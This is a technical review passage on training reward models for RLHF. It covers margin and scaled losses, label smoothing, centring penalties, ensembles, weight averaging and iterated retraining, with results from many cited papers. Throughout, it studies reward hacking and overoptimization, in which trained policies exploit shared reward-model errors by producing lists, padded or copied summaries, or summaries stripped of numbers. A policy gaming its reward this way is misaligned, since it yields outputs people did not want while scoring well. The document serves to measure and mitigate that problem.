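Nvidia tested a margin against another way of using the strength of a preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 6,766 pairs, each with a strength of 1, 2 or 3. Their "scaled" loss puts the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Scaling the loss is like training on a strong preference two or three times. At a gap of 2 with m = 3, the gradient is 0.36, about half that of the margin loss. At a gap of 5, it is 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the margin loss. Scaling therefore emphasizes strong preferences without requiring a particular distance between the scores.

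The same answers had individual helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The researchers first trained a model to predict these ratings by minimizing the squared error, (predicted rating − actual rating)². They then used this model as the starting checkpoint for training on preference pairs. The table gives the scores on RewardBench.

| Loss on preference pairs | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from the ratings model |
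|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin did not change the average score relative to the plain loss when training started from Llama. It raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The ratings model scored 93.0 before training on any preference pairs, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. Moving the weights further in the direction they had moved during this second stage raised the score to 94.1.

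Combining ratings with comparisons makes sense because each contains information the other lacks. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A rating shows whether both answers were good or both were poor, which a comparison leaves out.

The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies directly on the comparisons, using DPO versions of the three losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers and the score is corrected for length, the policies scored 40.4% with the plain loss, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with scaling. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The experiment also used no separate reward model.

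They then used the 94.1-point reward model for reinforcement learning. PPO raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6, while REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, raised it to 85.0. The reward model could therefore train a strong policy, but the choice of algorithm mattered far more than any difference they found between losses. Their main policy results don't include a run using a reward model trained with the plain loss, so these results don't show how much the combined training contributed.

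"Margin" can refer to several losses, so developers comparing recipes should check the formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the term for a weight of 1, 3 or 10 outside the logarithm, which is the scaled loss with steeper weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for max(0, m − Δ), which stops pushing two scores apart once the gap reaches m. Meta's version still has a gradient of 0.5 at that point.

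### Margins and soft labels from reward model agreement

Many datasets record only which answer won. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and estimated the strength of each preference by averaging the ten score gaps for that pair.

This average, μ, was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the reward models tended to score the answer labelled as worse higher, even though they had trained on that label. GPT-4's choice matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest μ, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many pairs with a strongly negative μ are therefore probably mislabelled, although GPT-4 may have some of the same biases as the reward models.

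The researchers used μ as an adaptive margin. Their printed formula adds it outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but their description implies −log σ(Δ − μ). In that form, a negative μ makes a suspicious label less influential. For example, when the gap Δ is 0, a μ of −3 reduces the gradient from 0.50 to 0.05.

They also used label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain:

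loss = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log(1 − σ(Δ))

If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model predicts a 90% preference. A wider gap raises the loss, so smoothing limits the gap, whereas a positive margin extends it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared the plain loss with four alternatives: the adaptive margin, flipping suspicious labels, flipping plus the margin, and smoothing suspicious labels plus the margin. The plain and margin-only models did best on the original validation labels but fluctuated on labels from GPT-4, which suggests they had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. The models trained on flipped or smoothed labels were more stable.

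The same difference appeared in PPO, which the researchers ran without a KL penalty. Late in training, KL distance rose rapidly and erratically with the plain and margin-only reward models, but steadily with the other three. Correcting doubtful labels therefore seems to have mattered more for stability than adding a margin. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies from all four alternatives clearly better than the policy from the plain loss. The gains on helpfulness were smaller. The test used only 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

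The same researchers also tried a contrastive loss, which trains the network to produce more distinct internal representations of different answers. With this loss, rewards during PPO were more stable and the policies were slightly better. Their other method, MetaRM, adapts the reward model to a changed policy.

More recent papers set the margin in other ways. *APLOT* (2025) uses optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) focuses on subjective tasks, where it argues that ignoring the distance between answers can make a reward model overfit noisy labels.

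### Keeping a text-generation loss

A reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, and the first updates through it can damage what the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original layer that predicts words alongside the scoring layer. Both layers use the same underlying network, and training minimizes

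loss = (1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss

In the simplest version, the second term is −log σ(β log π(chosen answer | prompt)), where π is the probability from the word-predicting layer and β is a constant. Minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen answers. This version was the most stable of the three tested. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only 63.8% with the network completely frozen, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training, so the network needs to change to learn preferences well.

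The researchers also ran an independent test of margins and label smoothing. The table gives average RewardBench scores, with the simple text-generation loss and a linear scoring layer in the last column.

| Starting model and training pairs | Plain | Margin | Label smoothing | Text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 69.5 |
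| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 78.3 |

The margin helped both Gemma models and hurt both Mistral models. Label smoothing was just as inconsistent. The text-generation loss helped in every case, and it helped Mistral most when there was less data. With 400,000 training pairs, it raised Gemma's accuracy by only 1.1 points on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, whose prompts and answers are unlike those in training.

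Yang and colleagues also tested optimization against these reward models, using a gold reward model to label 20,000 training pairs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, the Mistral reward model with the text-generation loss raised the gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain one. The margin also made the reward models somewhat harder to overoptimize, despite its poor RewardBench results with Mistral. In PPO, gold scores soon began to fall with the plain reward models but kept rising with the regularized ones. The advantage remained when the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the labels.

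These results support the text-generation loss better than accuracy alone would, but they come from small models and a simulated judge. The gold model was a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so it may share mistakes with the Mistral proxies. The improvement with Gemma makes it less likely that shared mistakes explain the whole effect.

Another regularizer trains the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and a paraphrase of it. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that this also made reward models less sensitive to other superficial changes, roughly halving the drop in accuracy these changes caused on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons. Final outputs produced using the regularized reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using a standard one.

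### Fixing the level of the scores

The pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use a fixed threshold. Llama 2's training rule depended on such a threshold for safety scores, so Meta added an auxiliary loss that used the annotators' safety labels to train the safety reward model to distinguish safe from unsafe answers.

With a cutoff of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Part of this rise could come from a general shift in the scores, which would have the same effect as a stricter cutoff, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rate. But average accuracy also rose, from 63.7% to 64.5%, which a uniform shift could not cause. Meta did not compare policies trained with and without this loss.

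A more general method is to add a centring penalty to the pairwise loss:

penalty = λ(r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the two scores. If λ is 0.01, scores of 102 and 101 give a penalty of 412, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give none, though the gap is 1 in both cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that TRL, an open-source training library, has a setting for this kind of penalty. However, *BaseReward* (2025) tested weights from 0 to 0.1 in a reward model for images and text, and then left regularization out of its default recipe.

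Centring each pair could cause difficulties when a developer refreshes the reward model. If the data contains an old pair of poor answers and a new pair of good answers to the same prompt, the penalty pulls the midpoint of both pairs towards zero, even though the new answers should score higher. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, avoid this by centring the whole batch:

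penalty = λ × (average score in the batch)²

The reward models were trained on 51,200 pairs labelled by a gold model. With the plain loss, their rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 on new prompts. It fell to 0.587 when the answers also came from new language models, so unfamiliar answers were a substantial problem too. Batch centring gave the best agreement with the gold model in all the tests. Reward models trained with a loss that pushed chosen and rejected scores further apart were consistently less accurate than those trained with the plain loss, which is another reason for caution about large margins.

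With 8-billion-parameter reward models, increasing λ from 0 to 0.01 lowered accuracy on easy comparisons and raised it on hard ones in RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

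Hong and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because accuracy on the hard pairs best predicts a policy's quality. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the model in the first row was another team's published checkpoint.

In the gold-model simulation, the policy trained with the plain reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while the policy trained with the centred one continued to improve. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the centred one (λ = 0.001) had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the plain loss, and its answers were about 39% shorter. The large fall in length is more notable than the small gain in score, and it suggests that the centred reward model encouraged less padding.

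It is unclear why batch centring helps. Hong and colleagues attribute the benefit to a penalty on extreme individual scores, but their printed formula depends only on the batch average, so a batch with scores of 100 and −100 would incur no penalty. A better overall score level alone can't explain the benefit either, because they trained their policies with a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, which cancels any constant added to the scores.

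Their derivation also shows that updates to the output layer depend on both the score gap and how differently the network represents the two answers. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) examines the resulting bias and proposes a normalized loss, NormBT, to correct it.

### Passes over the data and score normalization

The plain loss never reaches zero, so further passes over the same pairs keep widening the reward gap even where the model already ranks the responses correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy with the plain loss peaked at about 4,500 training steps and then declined, and that adding a margin did not prevent this. When they trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss soon approached zero while the validation loss rose. Label smoothing reduced this overfitting.

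The right number of passes therefore depends partly on the loss. Meta stopped after one, whereas some of Malik and colleagues' best reward models trained for two. A large margin makes extra passes riskier because pairs the model already ranks correctly still strongly affect the weights. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a related problem in reward models that learn from graded preferences and also learn the thresholds between grades. Without regularization, the scores of chosen and rejected answers kept moving apart. Penalizing large thresholds kept the reward model's scores bounded, but this result does not cover policies trained with that model.

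Even a well-trained reward model can have an awkward range of scores. Nvidia's 94.1-point model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, while the scores from its ratings model mostly stayed between 0 and 4. Ziegler and colleagues and Meta rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps such differences from changing the balance between the reward and the KL penalty when one reward model replaces another.

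This kind of normalization preserves the shape of the distribution. Suppose seven answers to a prompt score 0 and an eighth scores 8. After normalization, the eighth answer's advantage is 2.6, and it would still be 2.6 if its original score had been 80. If the eight scores were evenly spaced, the top answer's advantage would be only 1.5. One mistaken high score can therefore strongly influence the policy even after normalization.

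*SoliReward* (2025) attributes overoptimization in video generation partly to such outliers. The researchers included tied pairs in the reward model's training to teach it to give similar scores to equally good videos. When they then trained a video generator, the highest-ranked videos received smaller advantages. Squeezing scores into a fixed range, as Nvidia did in its Nemotron-Cascade experiments, also limits outliers, but it shrinks real differences between very good answers.

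## Tests of reward model ensembles

An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models, called its members. Disagreement among them can alert a developer that a score may be badly wrong, which a single reward model cannot do. Researchers usually train the members on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which change the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. The members agree where there are enough comparisons to determine the score, but may differ on unfamiliar answers, where the data does not determine it.

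Reward model ensembles are as old as RLHF in its present form. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that Christiano and colleagues averaged the rewards from several models in 2017.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
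- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer

Suppose three members score answer A at 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and answer B at 4.0, 3.5 and −0.3. The variance is 0.03 for A and 3.69 for B.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
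|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | B |
| Minimum | 1.80 | −0.30 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.00 | 2.03 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.56 | A |

The variance rule switches from B to A at a λ of about 0.11. If the third member is right about B, using the mean rewards the policy for exploiting the other two members' mistake. If the third member is wrong, using the minimum rejects a good answer. We can't tell from the scores alone which has happened, so using the cautious rules means losing some quality in return for protection against exploitation.

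These rules also need the members' scores to be on a common level, which the pairwise loss doesn't ensure. Adding 5 points to the third member's scores for both answers wouldn't change its preference or the gap between the two means. But the minimum would become 2.0 for A and 3.5 for B, so the minimum rule would choose B. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their reward models with the centring penalty on each pair, using a small weight of 0.01. The variance rule is also sensitive to scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one ensemble may not suit another.

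### A simulation in which the cautious rules worked

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. In one version of the data, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The researchers then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five proxies, using either best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers or 3,000 steps of PPO.

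In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized with noisy labels.

A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where zero falls on the scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often the gold model gave a higher score to the final answers obtained with an ensemble than to those obtained with a single reward model. The labels were noisy, and λ was 0.5.

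| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance rule | PPO, mean | PPO, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, simply averaging the reward models' scores brought most of the benefit. Penalizing disagreement between the models mattered more in PPO, which moves the policy much further from its starting point.

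Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy trained against it then improved much less.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean. Under the variance rule, with λ at 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that at least one member scored too highly, and the penalty largely prevented this.

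The ensemble's settings needed little tuning. Four members did noticeably better than three, a fifth added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Choosing one good reward model would have been harder, because the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

The simulation favours ensembles in one respect, because its labelling mistakes are random and don't consistently lean towards any kind of answer, whereas human labellers can share a preference for copied sentences or long answers.

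### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and answering helpfully in Anthropic's dialogues. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They built two kinds of ensemble from these models. The five members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretrained copy, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one.

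The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained copy and only 40% of the time if they started from different ones.

Sharing a pretrained copy also made the members' mistakes more alike. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.2 points. Scores from models with the same pretrained copy rose by 89% as much, and scores from models with other copies rose by 76% as much. The first figure is probably higher because models from the same copy overrated many of the same summaries, not because they were more accurate.

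This is probably because a reward model inherits most of its features from pretraining, and the comparisons can often be explained by several of them. If better summaries in the data tend to be longer and more complete, a reward model can fit the labels using either feature. Which one it uses depends partly on what pretraining made easy to detect. A new fine-tuning seed changes the output layer and the data order but leaves the inherited features in place, whereas a new pretraining seed changes the features themselves. In this experiment, the pretraining seed also changed which sample of the text each copy was trained on.

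The result casts doubt on the split-half check that Anthropic used to detect overoptimization. The check's two reward models were trained on separate comparisons but shared the same pretraining, so Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the check may understate overoptimization.

The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the supervised policy. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and each answer was selected from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

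| Task and size of each member | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

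Pretraining ensembles did best in every row of the results table, but one larger reward model was often as good as five smaller ones. For Reddit summaries, a single 770-million-parameter model beat a pretraining ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, even though the ensemble has more parameters in total. Five 770-million-parameter models and a single 3-billion-parameter model were about equal. On helpfulness, the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models scored 1.3 points higher. A developer who can obtain a larger checkpoint should probably try that first, and consider an ensemble if none is available or affordable.

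The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and also tried the minimum and the median. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. For the largest Reddit pretraining ensemble, the mean won 90.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the minimum.

### Errors that every member shares

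The same researchers then trained policies with PPO, and ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, they lowered the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 and scored the policies with the larger T5 model. The score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble. By this measure, policies trained with pretraining ensembles overoptimized only when the ensembles used the smallest reward models.

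That measure was too favorable because the larger T5 model had trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members and could share their mistakes. When the researchers instead judged quality with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further optimization lowered quality.

Reading the outputs of policies trained with pretraining ensembles showed what the members had in common:

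- On helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data were lists, and they were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Labellers had only slightly preferred longer and more extractive summaries.
- On a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states less has less to get wrong.

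The earlier invented example about answer length shows why disagreement gives no warning here. Every member learns from the short labelled answers that longer is better, so three members might score a 600-word answer at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, although its true quality is 1. The minimum is 5.9 and the variance is less than 0.01, so all three rules give the answer a high reward. Ensembles detect uncertainty best near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, and their members can all be wrong in the same direction far from that data.

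Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit in a formula. Let J be the number of members, σ² the variance of each member's error and ρ the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and five members cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, five members cut it only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5. Dividing σ² by the ensemble's variance gives the effective number of independent members.

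| Correlation between members' errors | Effective number with 5 members | Most that any number of members can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

They also bound how much quality best-of-n sampling loses when it picks the answer with the highest mean score instead of the best answer. For normally distributed errors, the bound grows with the square root of the product of the error variance and log n. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of five could therefore choose from about 100 answers with the same bound as a single reward model choosing from 16.

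Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the ensemble members' scores can reveal the part of the error that all members share. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better. Finding the shared error takes outside evidence, such as human labels or an exact check. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two judges whose mistakes are unrelated can separate the judges' mistakes from the ensemble's shared error.

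*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a compatible result for policy training. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward. This is also the policy people want if the members' errors cancel, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

### Several output heads on one network

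A full ensemble multiplies the memory and compute needed for scoring. The weights alone of five 72-billion-parameter reward models would take up 720 gigabytes, which would fill nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, and scoring each answer would take five forward passes.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single network several output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of their scores. Each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters. They used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against a network of the same size with three heads, then scored the policy with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Averaged over three seeds, its gold scores were similar to those of policies trained against three separate reward models, and both designs did better than one ordinary reward model. The network with three heads also needed only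 one pass over the comparisons, while the separate models trained for three.

This is surprising if ensembles work because their members are diverse, since the heads share every feature of the network beneath them. Gleave and Irving had earlier found that, in summarization, disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their more open-ended prompts explain the difference. They compared the heads only with a small ensemble whose members had the same pretraining, which is the weaker kind of ensemble. They used three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no benefit from more, although Coste and colleagues' simulation showed a clear improvement from three to four.

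### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, called an adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the correction could be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together, these contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble can share one copy of the large model and store a separate adapter for each member. This saves memory, though each member still has to process the answer.

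Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained an ensemble of five LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B, with a combined parameter count 1.25% of the model's. The ensemble was 71.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model. But disagreement among the adapters was a poor warning of overoptimization, because it rose steeply early in policy training, while answers were still improving, and then did little to distinguish good answers from overoptimized ones.

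The researchers therefore added a loss term that pushes the adapters' matrices to point in different directions. Accuracy rose to 72.0%, and disagreement now increased gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. A summarization policy trained on the mean reward from these more varied members still clearly overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean stopped the overoptimization across four seeds. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unfamiliar answers.

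Their results are stronger for summarization than for helpfulness because of the size of the gold models. The summarization gold model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 350 million for the reward models. The helpfulness gold model had only 3 billion, less than half the size of the reward models it was used to check. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two less resource-intensive designs, in which adapter ensembles prevented reward hacking more effectively than several heads on one network.

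### Averaging the weights

Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind eliminated the extra computation needed to score each response with several reward models. Their method, weight averaged reward models (WARM), trains several reward models and then averages their weights into a single model. This works because the members all come from the same pretrained model and fine-tuning doesn't move their weights far apart. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. The members differed in the order of their training data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (how often parts of the network are randomly switched off in training) and the supervised checkpoint they started from.

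"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" trained small PaLM reward models to judge Reddit summaries. A larger PaLM model supplied the labels and judged the final results. A policy trained against the average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single member 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten delayed overoptimization further but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate.

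WARM also did better than averaging scores, but limited resources meant the researchers could test score averaging only with a two-member ensemble. On unfamiliar summaries, the two methods were almost equally accurate when the labels were clean. The difference was clearer when the researchers deliberately corrupted 25% of the training labels. Averaging the weights then reduced the number of wrong labels the reward model memorized, whereas averaging the scores did not.

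A simplified two-layer model suggests why. If each member learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence on the average of many members' scores is proportional to p. In a network with averaged weights, the feature passes through two averaged layers, so its influence is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of members learn therefore outweighs one that 10% learn by 81 to 1 when weights are averaged, compared with 9 to 1 when scores are averaged. Features that few members learn are more likely to come from memorizing particular labels.

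By the same calculation, WARM can't reduce the influence of a feature that every member learns, because p = 1 for that feature. Ramé and colleagues expect that if the members rely on length, their average will too. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, WARM also can't combine members with different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the more effective kind of diversity, and its single merged model gives no measure of disagreement.

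### Larger models and developers' practice

The largest ensemble members in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of the reward model Nvidia used for Nemotron-Cascade. Eisenstein and colleagues saw no sign that increasing size alone makes seeds irrelevant. In their best-of-64 test, the apparent gain was smaller when measured by models from other pretrained copies, by 20% at 220 million parameters and 24% at 3 billion. It is unknown whether this continues at 70 billion, and pretraining several models of that size just to vary the seed would be extremely expensive.

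Recent research mostly tries to measure uncertainty without a full ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as too resource-intensive for large models. It instead trains one reward model to give a calibrated range with each score, then uses that range to adjust the policy's updates in GRPO. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also proposes a single reward model, one that outputs a probability distribution over scores. One of its methods calculates the reward under the worst plausible alternative to that distribution. For a normal distribution, this gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the same form as the rule Coste and colleagues tested. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes its uncertainty estimates either from ensembles or from prompting a language model.

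A single model's estimate of its own uncertainty may fail for the same reason an ensemble's does. If the training comparisons contain no 600-word answers, a calibration check on similar comparisons won't show whether the estimated range is right for a 600-word answer.

Developers' published recipes mostly rely on other safeguards. InstructGPT and Nemotron-Cascade each used a single reward model. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 used separate models for helpfulness and safety, but these were not an ensemble in this sense, because a difference between their scores did not indicate uncertainty. Weight averaging has had some use in practice. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists weight-averaged reward models among the rewards used in training.

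Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during policy training and left open whether ensembles help as much when a developer retrains on fresh comparisons. An ensemble reduces errors that vary between members, while new labels can correct errors that all members share, provided the labellers don't share them too. A developer who retrains can also combine reward models from successive rounds, or use disagreement between models to choose which answers people should label.

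## Simulations of how often and how to retrain

A developer with a new batch of comparisons must decide what to do with the old comparisons, the old reward models and the policy trained against those models. Researchers can test these choices one at a time in simulations with a gold reward model, without weeks of labelling for each round.

Two simulations are most relevant here. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, compares ways of carrying data and models from one round to the next. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares labelling once, retraining occasionally and updating after every 64 comparisons.

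### Four rounds with small models

Wolf and colleagues used small models so that they could repeat each experiment. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model for five passes and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

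They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. A single seed took about 35 hours on one data-centre GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours.

The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a policy at a KL distance of 200 would lose just 0.02 points of reward. The policies could therefore overoptimize freely. This makes weaknesses in a reward model easy to see, but it also makes these runs a harsher test than most developers' own runs.

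The researchers compared several options for each of three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The newest round's 1,000; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round, 1,000 in total |
| Reward used in PPO | The newest reward model; the mean or minimum of the scores from all rounds' models; one model with their averaged weights |
| Policy's starting point | The SFT model; the previous round's final policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

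### Old comparisons and new ones

In the first round, the average gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy passed a KL distance of about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model kept positive scores at the same distances, regardless of which comparisons their reward model had trained on. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200, and already scored highest in the second round.

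Much of that advantage probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also point to the larger dataset as an explanation. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons could therefore matter far more than adding a new batch to a million existing ones, as Meta did for Llama 2.

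The runs with equal amounts of data are better evidence about refreshing itself. The reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had 1,000 pairs in the fourth round, as the original had in the first. The policy also started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. The main difference was which policy's answers the gold model had labelled, and that was enough to prevent the collapse. Anthropic's controlled experiment with human labels could not separate the effect of refreshing as cleanly. However, this configuration had only four seeds.

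Old comparisons were still useful even when the total number of comparisons was fixed. In the fourth round, a sample drawn equally from all four rounds did slightly better than the newest 1,000 comparisons. Ensuring that each instruction appeared only once in the sample made little difference.

The gains faded after three rounds, and every configuration still had a little overoptimization after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted that repeated rounds would reduce errors on answers outside the training range but not errors from selecting for random noise in the scores. The remaining gap between proxy and gold scores fits that prediction, but noise may not explain the whole gap.

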